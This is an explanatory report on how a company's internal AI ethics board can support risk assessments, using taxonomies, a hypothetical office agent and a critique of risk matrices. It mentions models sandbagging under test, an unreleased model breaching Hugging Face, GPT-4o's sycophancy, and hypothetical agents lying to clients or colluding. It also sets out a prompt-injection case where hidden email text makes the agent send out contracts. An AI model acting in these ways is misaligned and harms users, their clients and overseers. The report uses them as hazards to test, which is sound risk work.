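# How an Internal AI Ethics Board Can Support a Company's Risk Assessments

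## What an AI ethics board is and what a risk assessment contains

An AI ethics board is a group that reviews the ethics and safety of what a company builds with artificial intelligence. Companies use various names for these groups, such as council, committee or advisory group, and often leave out the word "ethics". *How to design an AI ethics board* (Schuett, Reuel and Carlier, 2023) uses the term for any "collective body intended to promote an organization's ethical behavior", which includes groups of outsiders as well as staff. This report uses it only for groups of employees.

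Before a company releases a product, some of its staff, the assessment team, usually work out what could go wrong, how likely that is and how bad it would be. This is called a risk assessment. The ethics board then reviews the team's work. It can look for things the team missed, question the team's estimates, and take its doubts to people who can act on them.

### Directors, internal audit and outside bodies

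Several other groups also watch over a company, and it is easy to confuse an ethics board with them.

The members of a company's board of directors are legally responsible for overseeing the company. They set its strategic priorities, oversee its risks and can replace its executives, and an ethics board can do none of this. But many directors work only part-time and depend on management for information. Schuett and colleagues therefore think directors need an independent ally inside the company, and an ethics board could be one.

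Internal audit more commonly provides this support than an ethics board does. The department checks whether the company's way of managing risk works, and whether staff follow the law, outside standards and the company's own policies. If a company requires two people to sign every severity rating, internal audit would check that two people did sign, and perhaps whether the rule helps. An ethics board supporting the assessment would check whether the rating is right. The jobs can overlap, since an ethics board could also review risk management in general. Schuett and colleagues expect such a review to add little if the company already has internal audit, and possibly a lot if it does not.

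Meta's Oversight Board is the best-known outside body. Meta funds a trust, which funds a separate company, which contracts with the board's members, of whom there were 22 in 2023. The members decide what may stay on Facebook and Instagram, and their decisions bind Meta. In 2023, Schuett and colleagues knew of no other ethics board whose decisions were binding. The Oversight Board rules on content that users post, whereas an ethics board that supports risk assessments reviews a product before anyone outside the company uses it.

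### The three steps of a risk assessment

A hazard is a source of possible harm, such as an accident or a kind of misuse. A risk combines how likely a harm is with how severe it would be. A risk assessment has three steps: identification, analysis and evaluation. For example, a pharmacy chain might go through these steps if it wants to put a chatbot on its website to answer questions about medicines.

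1. **Identification.** The assessment team writes down what could cause harm. One entry is that the chatbot gives a parent the adult dose of a painkiller for a small child. The list of such entries, with a rating for each, is the risk register.
2. **Analysis.** The team estimates likelihood and severity. It puts 1,000 questions about children's doses to the chatbot and gets two dangerous answers. A pharmacist judges that either one could put a child in hospital.
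3. **Evaluation.** The team compares the result with what the company is willing to accept. If the company has set its limit at one such answer in 100,000, the risk is far too high.

What to do about it (block all questions about children, say) is a separate decision that comes afterwards.

Real assessments of the most capable models follow the same structure. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, published in May 2026 to meet legal requirements in California and the European Union, describes the company's process under nearly the same three headings. For identification, OpenAI names four categories of risk: cyberattacks; chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; harmful manipulation of people; and loss of human control over a model. The risks it covers include a model materially contributing to more than 50 deaths, or to a billion dollars of damage, in a single incident.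 For analysis, OpenAI estimates probability and severity, and uses tiers that describe what a model can do or help someone do. For evaluation, which it calls acceptance determination, it checks the remaining risk against those tiers and adds a safety margin.

Two details in OpenAI's framework show where risk assessments require judgement. OpenAI estimates probability and severity for three of its four categories but not for harmful manipulation, because its approach to that category is still at an early stage. An assessment can therefore list a hazard without a usable estimate of its risk. OpenAI has also treated some models as having crossed a danger threshold when its tests could not rule this out, even without direct evidence that they had. Test results alone cannot determine how much doubt is tolerable, so someone has to decide, and people outside the assessment team can reasonably have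 a view.

Schuett and colleagues give four reasons why assessing advanced AI is hard. The range of risks is wide and changes fast, which makes identification difficult. Company staff are often remote from the people their systems affect most, so they may miss or underrate a harm. Evaluation requires deciding how much risk is acceptable, and there is no settled answer. Finally, a model might learn to behave well only while people are testing it, which would make the analysis unreliable. This last problem was a worry about the future in 2023, but by April 2025 OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025), the company's main document on severe risks, included it as a research area under the name "sandbagging".

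An ethics board made up of employees from varied backgrounds may well think of a patient, customer or bystander whom the assessment team forgot, and it can argue about thresholds as competently as anyone. It has no obvious advantage in catching a model that behaves differently when it is being tested, because that takes technical skill, and the assessment team probably has more of it.

### The 2023 proposal and its 2024 version

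In a 2023 paper, Schuett and Carlier of the Centre for the Governance of AI, a research organisation, and Reuel, a researcher at Stanford University, asked how a company could design an ethics board to reduce risk. They used "risk" mainly to mean harm to large groups of people, above all to life and physical safety, and were less interested in lawsuits or bad publicity for the company.

They suggested six responsibilities. An ethics board could:

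- advise the directors;
- oversee the release of models and the publication of research;
- support risk assessments;
- review the company's risk management practices;
- interpret the company's ethics principles;
- act as a contact point for whistleblowers.

One ethics board could hold several of these responsibilities at once, and they can overlap. According to Schuett and colleagues, a board that oversees releases could review a model's risks itself or quickly check someone else's review. Either task would also support a risk assessment.

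The options under "supporting risk assessments" take up five sentences. They contain these contributions:

- **Flagging missing hazards** with a risk taxonomy, an ordered classification of hazards that can serve as a checklist against the risk register.
- **Commenting on a heatmap**, a coloured grid that places each risk by its likelihood and severity. Another name for it is a risk matrix.
- **Trying to get around a safety filter**, the software that blocks harmful requests to a model or harmful outputs from it.
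- **Commissioning a red team or a third-party audit.** A red team is a group of people who search for harmful behaviour or weaknesses as an adversary would. In a third-party audit, an outside organisation assesses a model or a company's practices against stated criteria.
- **Reporting to the directors**, who have the power to intervene.
- **Delaying or vetoing a release**, if the company has given the ethics board that power. One way to give it is a release gate, a rule that a model may not go out until a named person or body has approved it.

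The passage lists ideas and cites other work on most of the tools, but it gives no procedure for an ethics board to follow and no evidence that the board's use of them reduces risk. Schuett and colleagues acknowledged this. Some companies already took extensive measures before a release, and they thought it unclear how much an ethics board would add. They also recognized that other teams might become less careful if they knew someone would check their work.

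The journal *AI and Ethics* published a revised version, *How to design an AI ethics board* (2024), on 15 February 2024. Its main text lists five responsibilities: advising leadership, overseeing development and deployment, interpreting ethics principles, taking measures against extreme risks, and selecting members of the company's board of directors. The paper lists these five because existing ethics boards already had them, and it puts some further suggestions in an appendix. The main list no longer includes supporting risk assessments, reviewing risk management practices, or serving whistleblowers.

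The idea remains in the main text, however. Under development and deployment, the paper still suggests that an ethics board could review a model's risks, check existing reviews or commission an outside one. It also still advises members to spend more time on the work if they support assessments before a release, because such cases are complex and the stakes are high. The change looks more like reclassification than a change of mind. In early 2024 the paper could cite real examples of ethics boards that gave advice or oversaw projects, but apparently no comparably clear example of one whose stated job was to support risk assessments.

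### Internal bodies that do such work

A clearer example is the Responsibility and Safety Council at Google DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory. In December 2025, the laboratory said the Council monitors emerging risks, reviews ethics and safety assessments, and puts technical and policy measures in place (Google DeepMind, 2025). The Council has also recommended whether a project should continue and under what conditions.

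Approval of a release happens elsewhere. In its yearly report on responsible AI, Google (2026) names a Launch Review forum at Google DeepMind that approves model releases, so the forum works as a release gate. The same report, which Richardson and King (2026) introduced in *Our 2026 Responsible AI Progress Report*, also describes an AGI Futures Council, where senior managers at Google sit together with directors of its parent company, Alphabet. ("AGI" stands for artificial general intelligence, roughly AI that can match people at most intellectual work.)

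OpenAI's equivalent is the Safety Advisory Group, made up of OpenAI leaders from different parts of the company. The chief executive, or someone the chief executive designates, appoints the members and their chair for one-year terms. The group reads the reports on what a new model can do and on how well its safeguards work. It can then recommend release, ask for more tests, or find the safeguards insufficient and propose better ones. The group itself approves the descriptions of how each severe harm could come about and decides, in unclear cases, whether the framework covers a model. It can only make recommendations about release, and OpenAI states that its leadership can decide without the group's participation, though a committee of the directors can review the decision afterwards.

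These rules date from April 2025 and may soon change. When OpenAI (2026) announced its governance framework in May 2026, it called the Preparedness Framework the foundation of its approach, and the new document refers to the same appendix for who decides. During a later test, one of OpenAI's unreleased models broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. In August the company said it was rewriting the Preparedness Framework, as Constantin (2026) reported in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*. Still, the company applied the existing framework in *Path to Astra*, dated 1 September 2026, when it gave its Astra model the highest rating for cyberattack capability.

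Microsoft's AI ethics body is the AETHER (AI, Ethics and Effects in Engineering and Research) Committee. In 2023 it had 20 members, advised the company's leadership and regularly invited engineers to its working groups.

| Body | Who sits on it | What it may decide | Source and date |
|---|---|---|---|
| Google DeepMind's Responsibility and Safety Council | Employees, apparently alongside other jobs | Reviews assessments and recommends whether and how a project continues; a separate forum approves releases | Google DeepMind, December 2025 |
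| OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group | OpenAI leaders whom the chief executive or a delegate appoints for a year | Recommends on safeguards and release; cannot block a decision | OpenAI, April 2025; framework still in use in September 2026 |
| Microsoft's AETHER Committee | 20 members | Advises leadership | Schuett and colleagues, 2023 |

All three bodies advise, and none is described as having the final say on a release. They differ more in how closely they are involved in the decision. The Safety Advisory Group has a fixed role in every release covered by OpenAI's framework, whereas AETHER's task in 2023 was to advise on "the challenges and opportunities presented by AI innovations", which could involve it heavily or very little in a particular case.

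### What a company gains and loses by keeping the ethics board inside

The main advantage of an internal ethics board is its access to information. Employees know whom to ask and understand how the company really works. Outsiders depend on public information and what the company chooses to share, and may need a long time to form an accurate picture.

An internal ethics board is less independent than an outside one. Senior management can disband it at any time, and its members may find it harder to speak openly about a risk when the remedy would cost the company money, because they have their careers to consider. The board's decisions also have no legal force. A company can sign a contract to follow an outside body's decisions, though it could usually still break the contract and pay compensation. Creating even that much of an obligation to a committee of its own staff is very difficult, perhaps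 impossible. An internal board therefore depends on good relations with management or the directors.

This is mostly reasoning from how companies work, and Schuett and colleagues offer no measurements for it, but recent events fit it. DIGITIMES's *Google moves AI safety team into global affairs in DeepMind overhaul* (August 2026) reported that Google was moving a responsibility team of about 90 people out of DeepMind and closer to its lobbying and policy staff. Some inside the company feared that the team would become less independent and less able to spot risks in new models. According to Constantin's *OpenAI preparedness team* (2026), the *Financial Times* reported that in July OpenAI had disbanded its preparedness team, which assessed catastrophic risks from its models, but OpenAI disputes this and says the team remains. Neither team is an ethics board, but an ethics board of employees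 could be reorganised in the same way.

Outside boards can also be shut down or lose their members. Google closed its Advanced Technology External Advisory Council one week after announcing it in 2019, following protests over some of its members. At Axon, which makes Tasers, nine of the eleven members of an outside ethics board resigned in 2022 after the company announced plans for Taser-carrying drones in schools without consulting them. They could resign publicly and keep their main jobs, which an employee who objects to a release may not be able to do.

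When an ethics board starts checking a risk assessment, its access to information probably matters more than its independence. The board cannot find gaps in a risk register it has not seen, or question a rating without knowing the test results behind it. Independence matters more towards the end, when the board has found a serious problem and the release date is close.

### An example: the office agent

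Suppose a company is six weeks from releasing an office agent, an AI system that carries out tasks by itself rather than only answering questions like a chatbot. The agent reads a user's email, browses the web and sends messages in the user's name. If a sales manager asked it to arrange a dinner for a visiting client, it would search the manager's email for the date and the client's diet, look for nearby restaurants, write to one of them and send the client the address.

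Each of these abilities is familiar, but the combination makes the agent harder to assess, because it reads text written by strangers, has access to private correspondence and can act before the user has looked at what it is doing.

The company's assessment team has completed a risk register that lists 12 hazards and rates each for likelihood and severity. The hazards include a message that goes to the wrong person, a confidential attachment that reaches an outsider, and an invented price in an offer to a customer. The team has also tested a safety filter meant to stop harmful requests and messages.

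The company also has an ethics board, made up of employees from several departments who serve on it alongside their normal jobs. They have just received the register. Six weeks gives them time to read it closely and debate the ratings, but it may not be enough to hire an outside auditor, wait for the findings and have the engineers fix the problems.

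## Using a risk taxonomy to find missing hazards

People who review a list of hazards tend to focus on the ones already there. To notice what is missing, the ethics board needs to compare the risk register with something outside it. The quickest option is an existing risk taxonomy, because making a new one is slow. In *Risk assessment at AGI companies*, Koessler and Schuett (2023) note that one taxonomy of risks from language models had 23 authors. They review techniques from finance, aviation, nuclear power and biological laboratories, and strongly recommend taxonomies because a company that looks for risks without any structure will probably miss some.

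### The procedure

Schuett and colleagues left the procedure open. A workable version has four steps.

1. Choose a taxonomy with categories narrow enough to be empty. Almost every register has something under "security", but it may have nothing under "attacks on the AI system itself".
2. Put each entry in the register into the category that fits it best, going by the category's description and not just its title. Two members should do this separately and then compare, since a disagreement often means that the entry is vague.
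3. List the categories that have no entry.
4. For each empty category, ask the assessment team for either a new entry or a written reason why the product does not need one.

The fourth step matters most, because a busy team can easily ignore a list of blanks. The reason for each blank should state a fact that another person could check, such as "the agent cannot make payments", rather than just "not applicable". If the company lets the agent make payments next year, anyone who rereads the file can see that the category needs another look.

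With 12 entries, two people could probably finish the first three steps in an afternoon. Writing the reasons will take longer because the assessment team has to look things up.

### Taxonomies an ethics board could use

The largest collection is the AI Risk Repository at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT). Its website, MIT AI Risk Initiative's *What are the risks of Artificial Intelligence?*, offers a free database of more than 1,700 risks from 74 published frameworks and sorts them in two ways. The domain taxonomy groups risks by the kind of harm into seven domains and 24 subdomains. The causal taxonomy sorts them by whether a human or an AI system causes the risk, whether it is intentional, and whether it arises before or after release.

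The domain taxonomy is better for finding gaps because its subdomains are fairly narrow and have short descriptions. An ethics board should record subdomains by name, not number, because the website and the accompanying paper number two of them differently.

A second list comes from the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI, a voluntary way for companies to meet some of their obligations under the EU's AI Act. According to ALLAI's *GPAI COP Policy Analysis* (2025), a company that signs the code must list possible risks to public health, safety, public security, fundamental rights and society, and describe scenarios in which they could occur. AI Frontiers' *How the EU's Code of Practice Advances AI Safety* lists four risks that a company must always consider, including cyberattacks and loss of human control. The same four appear in OpenAI's governance framework.

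These four are too few and too extreme to serve as a checklist for an office product. The code's account of where risks come from is more useful. It directs companies to look at what a model can do, its tendencies (such as making things up), and what it has access to, such as tools. For the office agent, looking at access would identify the mailbox as a possible source of risk.

The code may not apply to the company. On the Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter* page, the experts who led the drafting write that they expected the chapter to concern only about 5 to 15 providers. The chapter also covers the models themselves, not the systems that other companies build with them.

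*Taxonomy of Risks posed by Language Models* (2022), an early example by Weidinger and colleagues at DeepMind, covers six areas: discrimination and hate speech, information hazards such as privacy leaks, misinformation, malicious uses, harms from how people interact with the system, and environmental and socioeconomic harms. It was a good list for programs that produce text, but it has no category for attacks on the AI system itself or for a system that pursues a goal its user did not intend. Both risks matter a great deal for an agent that sends email.

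### How much a typical framework covers

*The AI Risk Repository* (Slattery, Saeri and colleagues, 2024) also measures how complete the existing frameworks are. The team searched the academic literature and preprint servers and retrieved 17,288 records. Software that learned from the team's choices ranked the records by likely relevance, so they screened only 7,945 and read 91 in full. Of these, 43 proposed a broad classification of AI risks. By December 2025, experts and other readers had suggested another 122 documents, and 31 qualified, bringing the total to 74.

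The researchers then copied 1,725 risks from the documents, keeping the original wording. They started with the taxonomy by Weidinger and colleagues and revised it until it had a place for every relevant risk. This gave them the 24 subdomains, so they could count how many each document mentioned.

No framework covered all 24 subdomains. The median was 8, and the range was 1 to 20. Weidinger and colleagues covered 13. Coverage of the seven broader domains was much higher, averaging 67% per document.

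| Domain | Subdomains | Frameworks that mention the domain | Least-mentioned subdomain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Discrimination and toxicity | 3 | 70% | Unequal performance across groups, 16% |
| Privacy and security | 2 | 67% | Attacks on AI systems, 34% |
| Misinformation | 2 | 47% | Pollution of the information ecosystem, 16% |
| Malicious actors and misuse | 3 | 73% | Fraud, scams and targeted manipulation, 37% |
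| Human-computer interaction | 2 | 52% | Overreliance and unsafe use, 33% |
| Socioeconomic and environmental harm | 6 | 77% | Competitive dynamics, 21% |
| AI system safety, failures and limitations | 6 | 78% | AI welfare and rights, 3% |

I would not read the median as a measure of carelessness.

Some documents are narrow on purpose, such as one of the two that cover a single subdomain, which deals only with interactions between AI agents. Usually only one person sorted each risk, and the researchers have not tested whether outsiders would sort them the same way. The taxonomy also comes from the same 74 documents it is used to assess, so it cannot reveal a hazard that all of them overlooked. Still, a company that adopts one published framework as its checklist without comparing it with others will probably leave many kinds of harm unexamined. Koessler and Schuett recommend keeping several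 taxonomies for this reason.

### The office agent's register

Suppose the ethics board uses the repository's 24 subdomains for the office agent. Two members sort the 12 entries as follows.

| Entry in the register | Subdomain |
|---|---|
| 1. A message goes to the wrong person | Compromise of privacy |
| 2. A confidential attachment reaches an outsider | Compromise of privacy |
| 3. A reply mentions a colleague's sick leave | Compromise of privacy |
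| 4. An offer to a customer contains an invented price | False or misleading information |
| 5. A summary reverses the meaning of an email | False or misleading information |
| 6. The agent books a meeting on the wrong day | Lack of capability or robustness |
| 7. The agent deletes an email that the user needs | Lack of capability or robustness |
| 8. The agent sends the same message 20 times | Lack of capability or robustness |
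| 9. The agent sends an insulting message | Exposure to toxic content |
| 10. Replies are worse in languages other than English | Unequal performance across groups |
| 11. A user has the agent send scam emails | Fraud, scams and targeted manipulation |
| 12. Users approve drafts without reading them | Overreliance and unsafe use |

The entries fall into seven subdomains and leave 17 empty. The assessment team can explain 12 of the empty ones. For weapons and cyberattacks, for example, it writes that the agent cannot run code and that the model's supplier has published its own tests. For environmental harm, it points to the company's yearly energy report.

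The other five lead to new entries:

- Unfair discrimination: a manager asks the agent which job applicants to answer first, and it favours some names over others.
- Surveillance: an employer connects the agent to staff mailboxes and asks who is looking for another job.
- An AI system pursuing its own goals: the agent has to get a meeting confirmed, so it tells the client that a competitor has already accepted.
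- Multi-agent risks: the client uses an agent too, and the two agree on a discount that neither user has seen.
- Attacks on AI systems: a stranger takes control of the agent by sending it an email.

The last one is the most urgent, and the ethics board writes it out in full:

> A stranger emails the user and hides instructions to the agent in the message, for instance as white text on a white background. The user asks the agent to summarise the day's mail. The agent treats the hidden text as a request from the user, searches the mailbox for contracts and sends them to the stranger. This harms the user's clients as well as the user. Entry 2 covers the same harm, but only when the agent causes it by mistake. The tests for entry 2 used ordinary emails, so they could not have revealed this attack. Please add it as a separate hazard and test it before release.

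The comparison with entry 2 is important because the assessment team could otherwise reply that it has already covered leaked attachments. The causal taxonomy makes the difference easy to see. Ten of the 12 entries describe an unintentional error by the agent, and only the scam emails involve a person who means harm. In the repository, by contrast, the most common combination is intentional harm by a human after release, at 18% of risks. Unintentional harm by an AI system after release accounts for 14%. The team evidently focused on the agent's mistakes and hardly considered attackers.

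The causal taxonomy also shows that all 12 hazards arise after release, which may prompt someone to ask whose mailboxes the testers are using now.

### A hazard that OpenAI did not test for

In April 2025, OpenAI withdrew an update to GPT-4o, the model behind its chatbot ChatGPT, because the update made the model sycophantic, or too eager to please. The model flattered users but also confirmed their doubts, fuelled their anger and encouraged impulsive decisions. OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o* reports that 500 million people were using ChatGPT each week.

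OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes the review before the release. The company ran automated tests of the model's abilities and behaviour, with generally good results. Its safety tests, which could block a release, mostly concerned malicious users, along with some high-stakes topics such as suicide. A small group of users tried the new version and seemed to like it. None of OpenAI's pre-deployment tests tracked sycophancy.

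Experienced staff also spent time talking to the model, and some said its behaviour "felt" slightly off. OpenAI had to decide whether to hold back the update because of these impressions alone, despite good test results and happy users. It released the update, and later said this was "the wrong call". The rollout finished on Friday 25 April. By Sunday the problem was clear, and on Monday OpenAI began restoring the previous version, which took about a day.

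A taxonomy could have helped, even though sycophancy is not one of the repository's 24 subdomains and the paper mentions it only as one cause of false or misleading information. The subdomain "overreliance and unsafe use" includes emotional dependence and bad advice in a crisis, which is close to what worried OpenAI afterwards. The first version of the repository had been public since August 2024, so a reviewer who asked for the relevant test in each subdomain could have noticed that there was none for overreliance and unsafe use.

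However, asking only for a register entry might have achieved nothing. OpenAI's staff had been discussing sycophancy in GPT-4o for some time, and the company's published rules for its models discouraged it, but the tests that decided the release did not cover it. Researchers there were already studying emotional reliance, but their work had not become part of the release process. An ethics board should therefore ask which register entry covers each category and which test result would stop the release, and should treat a category with an entry but no test as still empty.

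The update's modest size was probably part of the problem. OpenAI had expected it to be fairly subtle and did not announce it in advance. The EU code calls for a full risk assessment before a significant update as well as before a new release, according to CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, but someone still has to judge which updates are significant. OpenAI concluded that no launch is small, and promised to add tests for sycophancy and to let behavioural problems block a release even when the only evidence is a tester's judgement. The details about OpenAI come from the company's own unflattering account, published a week after the rollout.

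### Where a taxonomy falls short

A taxonomy contains only hazards that somebody has already thought of. Only 7% of the frameworks in the repository mention risks from interactions between AI agents, although the office agent will interact with other agents as soon as its users' clients have them. Taxonomies also go out of date. The repository grew from about 770 categories of risk in August 2024 to more than 1,700 in December 2025, according to the MIT AI Risk Initiative's *Repository Update* (2025). Many of these categories overlap, so the number of distinct hazards has grown by less, but an ethics board should still keep its copy current. Koessler and Schuett suggest reviewing a taxonomy every three or six months.

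Broad categories can hide gaps. If the ethics board had sorted the office agent's register into the seven domains, every domain except socioeconomic and environmental harm would have had at least one entry. "Privacy and security" would have looked especially well covered, with three entries, and nobody would have asked about hidden instructions.

Even the subdomains are sometimes too broad. When the agent arranges dinner for a client, it tells a restaurant what the client can eat, which may reveal the client's religion or an illness. The procedure would never flag this hazard because it belongs under privacy, which already has three entries.

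It makes more sense for the ethics board to check all 24 subdomains once, and then read the individual risks only for the few that are closest to what the product does. For the office agent, those are privacy, attacks and multi-agent risks. Demanding an answer on all 1,725 risks with six weeks to go would encourage people to tick boxes and write very short answers. The board has to choose the subdomains itself, because the repository does not record how likely or severe a risk is. Until somebody rates them, a gap in the assessment for environmental harm looks as important as one for hidden instructions.

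### Finding hazards that are not on the list

Other methods start from the product and its surroundings. Koessler and Schuett describe two that a group can try with little more than a whiteboard.

Scenario analysis works forwards, from possible futures to the risks they would bring. The group picks a few driving forces (events or trends that could change the situation) and combines them into scenarios. It then writes a short story for each scenario and asks what could go wrong. For the office agent, the driving forces might be whether most people who receive its messages also use agents, and whether users still check its messages before it sends them. Each of these has two outcomes, so combining them gives four scenarios.

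In the most worrying scenario, everyone uses an agent and nobody checks what the agents do. Two agents could then negotiate a delivery date, confirm it with each other and order the goods before anyone at either company knows. A group that had considered only today's customers might not have thought of this.

The method gives no guidance on which driving forces to choose, so the result depends heavily on who takes part. There is also little evidence that scenarios developed this way come true. This lack of evidence matters less than it would for a forecast, because the ethics board only needs a hazard plausible enough to test.

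The fishbone method works backwards from a harm to its causes. The group writes the harm at the head of a diagram shaped like a fish skeleton and labels the bones with types of cause, such as equipment, people, environment, methods, management and money. For each type, the group keeps asking "why?" or "how might that occur?" until the answers stop being useful. In an aviation example, the harm is a tyre failure. One cause is that the tyres were mismatched, because somebody had replaced an old tyre with a newer version.

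For the office agent, the ethics board could put entry 2, a confidential attachment reaching an outsider, at the head. Under equipment, the agent may confuse two contacts with the same name. Under people, a user may approve the message without opening the attachment. Under environment, someone asks what else is in the mailbox and finds text from strangers, which is another way to identify the hazard of hidden instructions. Under methods, the test mailboxes may never have contained two people with the same name.

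This technique takes less time than most others, and it is well suited to an entry that seems complete. But it handles only simple chains of cause and effect, so it would be a poor way to study two agents that keep reacting to each other. If the group leaves out a type of cause, it will also miss every cause of that type.

Records of past incidents can reveal hazards that a risk assessment missed or underestimated. The repository now includes a taxonomy based on 499 publicly reported incidents with generative AI and another based on 135 incidents with chatbots. The MIT AI Risk Initiative also runs an incident tracker that sorts cases by risk domain, cause, severity and the people affected. The initiative's *Introducing the AI Risk Navigator* describes a tool that shows the risks and incidents for a subdomain side by side.

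When the assessment team lists no hazard in a category and explains why, the ethics board can search an AI incident database for that kind of harm. If similar products have already caused it, the team needs a better reason for leaving the category empty. Finding no incidents is much weaker evidence, because the database lacks incidents that nobody reported, and a new kind of product has hardly any history.

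Finally, the ethics board can ask the people who would be harmed. According to Schuett and colleagues, they often belong to historically marginalised communities. The EU code recognises the value of involving representatives of civil society, including people without technical expertise. An ethics board made up of employees can do part of this through its choice of members. Someone who keeps a religious diet may see the problem with the restaurant email at once, and a personal assistant will know which messages a manager would always want to check before they are sent.

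No employee can speak for a whole group, though, and some of the people at risk do not work for the company. The client whose diet the agent passes on never chose to use it and may not know it exists. A few conversations with people who receive such messages would fit into the six weeks and should take place before the assessment team closes the register.

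## Commenting on likelihood and severity ratings

The five entries from the taxonomy bring the office agent's register to 17 hazards. The assessment team cannot work on all of them in six weeks, so it rates each one for likelihood and severity and plots the results on a heatmap. The ethics board then comments on the ratings. Its members first need to know how heatmaps work, because the grid's design can put hazards in the wrong order even when all the team's estimates are correct.

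### How a heatmap works

Koessler and Schuett describe the usual way to build a risk matrix. The company draws up one scale for likelihood and one for severity, each with three to five bands. A band can be a range of numbers or a word such as "major". The likelihood scale must also state the time period it covers. The company then gives every combination of bands a priority, usually shown as a colour or a score, and attaches rules to the priorities.

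Suppose the office agent's heatmap has three bands on each scale. Likelihood means the chance that the harm happens in the first year, across all customers. The score in each cell is the likelihood band number multiplied by the severity band number.

| | Severity 1: under 10 people harmed | Severity 2: 10–100 people | Severity 3: over 100 people |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Likelihood 3: over 10% a year** | 3 (yellow) | 6 (red) | 9 (red) |
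| **Likelihood 2: 1–10% a year** | 2 (green) | 4 (yellow) | 6 (red) |
| **Likelihood 1: under 1% a year** | 1 (green) | 2 (green) | 3 (yellow) |

The company requires the team to reduce red risks before release and write a plan for yellow ones. It accepts green ones as they are.

Koessler and Schuett strongly recommend risk matrices to companies that build advanced AI. Matrices are easy to use and give senior managers and auditors a quick overview of the risks. A company can also compare very different risks on the same matrix, such as a lawsuit and a catastrophe, and decide which to deal with first.

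They also see several problems. Somebody has to decide how many injuries are as bad as a given financial loss, and there is no correct answer. Ratings also depend on how finely the team divides its hazards. For example, a leaked attachment that has a 12% likelihood and would harm 50 people scores 6, which is red. If the team splits it into four causes with a 3% likelihood each, every cause scores 4, which is yellow, although the agent is no safer. Finally, priorities cannot be added together, so two risks in the lowest category are not necessarily as important as one in the next.

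When likelihood is too uncertain to rate, Koessler and Schuett suggest rating vulnerability, which depends mainly on how well the existing safeguards would prevent or limit the harm. This could suit attacks in which a stranger hides instructions in an email, because the team can describe what would stop the attackers even though it doesn't know how many people will try.

### How correct ratings produce a wrong order

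Multiplying a hazard's likelihood by the number of people it would harm gives the expected harm, roughly the average per year if the same year could happen many times. Three hazards show how far this can differ from the score:

| Hazard | Likelihood | People harmed | Expected harm | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 9% | 90 | 8.1 | 2 × 2 = 4 |
| B | 1.1% | 11 | 0.12 | 2 × 2 = 4 |
| C | 90% | 9 | 8.1 | 3 × 1 = 3 |

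Hazards A and B are in the same cell, although the expected harm from A is 67 times that from B. Each likelihood band and each severity band spans a factor of ten, so the expected harm from two hazards in the middle cell can differ by a factor of up to 100.

B scores higher than C, so a team that works down the list would deal with B first, even though C has 67 times the expected harm.

Multiplying the band numbers is part of the problem. These numbers only put things in order, like school grades, and Krisper (2021) points out in *Problems with Risk Matrices Using Ordinal Scales* that multiplying such numbers has no defined meaning. Adding them would be better here because each band covers values about ten times those of the band below, so moving up one band should count the same for likelihood as for severity. B and C would then tie at 4. Adding cannot prevent every reversal, though, because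 the bands would be just as wide.

Krisper also repeats an example that uses a real matrix from a US military standard. One leak spills an ounce of fuel five times an hour, and another spills ten pounds once a week. Both get the highest frequency rating, but the small leak counts as negligible in severity, so its risk is medium, while the large leak's risk is high. Over a week, the small leak loses 52.5 pounds of fuel, more than five times as much as the large one.

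### Cox's results

The fuel example comes from Tony Cox, whose work started much of the modern criticism of risk matrices. Cox (2008) found in *What's Wrong with Risk Matrices?* that a typical matrix can correctly and unambiguously compare only a small fraction (for example, less than 10%) of randomly chosen pairs of hazards. Two people may also give the same risk opposite ratings because they must interpret the categories. Cox noted that little research had rigorously tested whether matrices improve decisions.

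Cox also worked out which colourings make sense at all. The blog post Eight to Late's *Cox’s risk matrix theorem and its implications for project risk management* (2009) explains the three conditions:

- Every hazard in a red cell carries more risk than every hazard in a green cell.
- A hazard whose likelihood and severity both rise gradually cannot go from green to red without passing through another colour.
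- Red and green cells have consistent colours, so that cells with equally large risks are both red, and cells with equally small risks are both green.

Under the first condition, a red cell cannot share an edge with a green one. A line through all hazards with the same expected harm slopes downwards, since a lower likelihood has to go with a higher severity. Cell edges are horizontal or vertical, so if a red and a green cell shared an edge, such a line would cross it. Part of the green cell would then lie above the line and part of the red cell below it, so some green hazards would be worse than some red ones.

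For a matrix with three colours and three bands on each scale, only one colouring meets all the conditions. The lowest row and the lowest column are green, the cell that is highest on both scales is red, and the other three cells are yellow.

The office agent's heatmap fails this test. A hazard with a likelihood of 0.99% that would harm 99 people is green, and the company accepts it. If the likelihood rises to 1.01% and the number of people to 101, the hazard is red and the team must reduce it before release, even though the expected harm has risen only from 0.98 people to 1.02.

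Cox's colouring has its own drawback, because it makes every hazard with a likelihood under 1% green, even one that would harm a million people. An ethics board that worries about rare disasters should not accept that. The lowest band goes down to zero, so it includes both hazards that will practically never happen and some that are merely unlikely. The company could add more bands at the bottom, until the lowest contains only likelihoods that nobody would worry about.

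Cox's most serious finding is that a matrix can do worse than chance when frequency and severity are negatively correlated, so that the more frequent harms are usually milder. *Can Public Health Risk Assessment Using Risk Matrices Be Misleading?* (Vatanpour, Hrudey and Dinu, 2015) shows how. Suppose both scales run from 0 to 1, anything above 0.5 counts as high, and a hazard's frequency and severity always add up to 0.75. A hazard with a frequency of 0.40 and a severity of 0.35 is rated low because it is low on both scales, and its risk is 0.40 × 0.35 = 0.14. A hazard with a frequency of 0.65 and a severity of 0.10 is rated medium because its frequency is high, but its risk is only 0.065.

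In this setup, every medium hazard carries less risk than every low one. Using the colours to rank a medium hazard against a low one would therefore always give the wrong order, which is worse than tossing a coin.

Hazards rarely follow such an exact pattern, but Vatanpour and colleagues expect a negative correlation between likelihood and severity in many, if not most, of the situations where people use matrices. Companies work hardest to prevent the worst accidents, which makes those accidents rare. The office agent probably fits the pattern too, with many meetings scheduled for the wrong day and very few stolen contracts.

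### Why many people still use matrices

Vatanpour and colleagues tested Cox's warning on real data: 12 infections that a patient in Canada could catch from a blood transfusion. Frequency and severity had a strong negative correlation (−0.81). Risks within the "low" category differed by a factor of 1,000, much as Cox would have predicted. But every risk the matrix rated medium was larger than every risk it rated low, as it should be. The researchers found a reversal only after they added artificial hazards generated from a curve fitted to the data.

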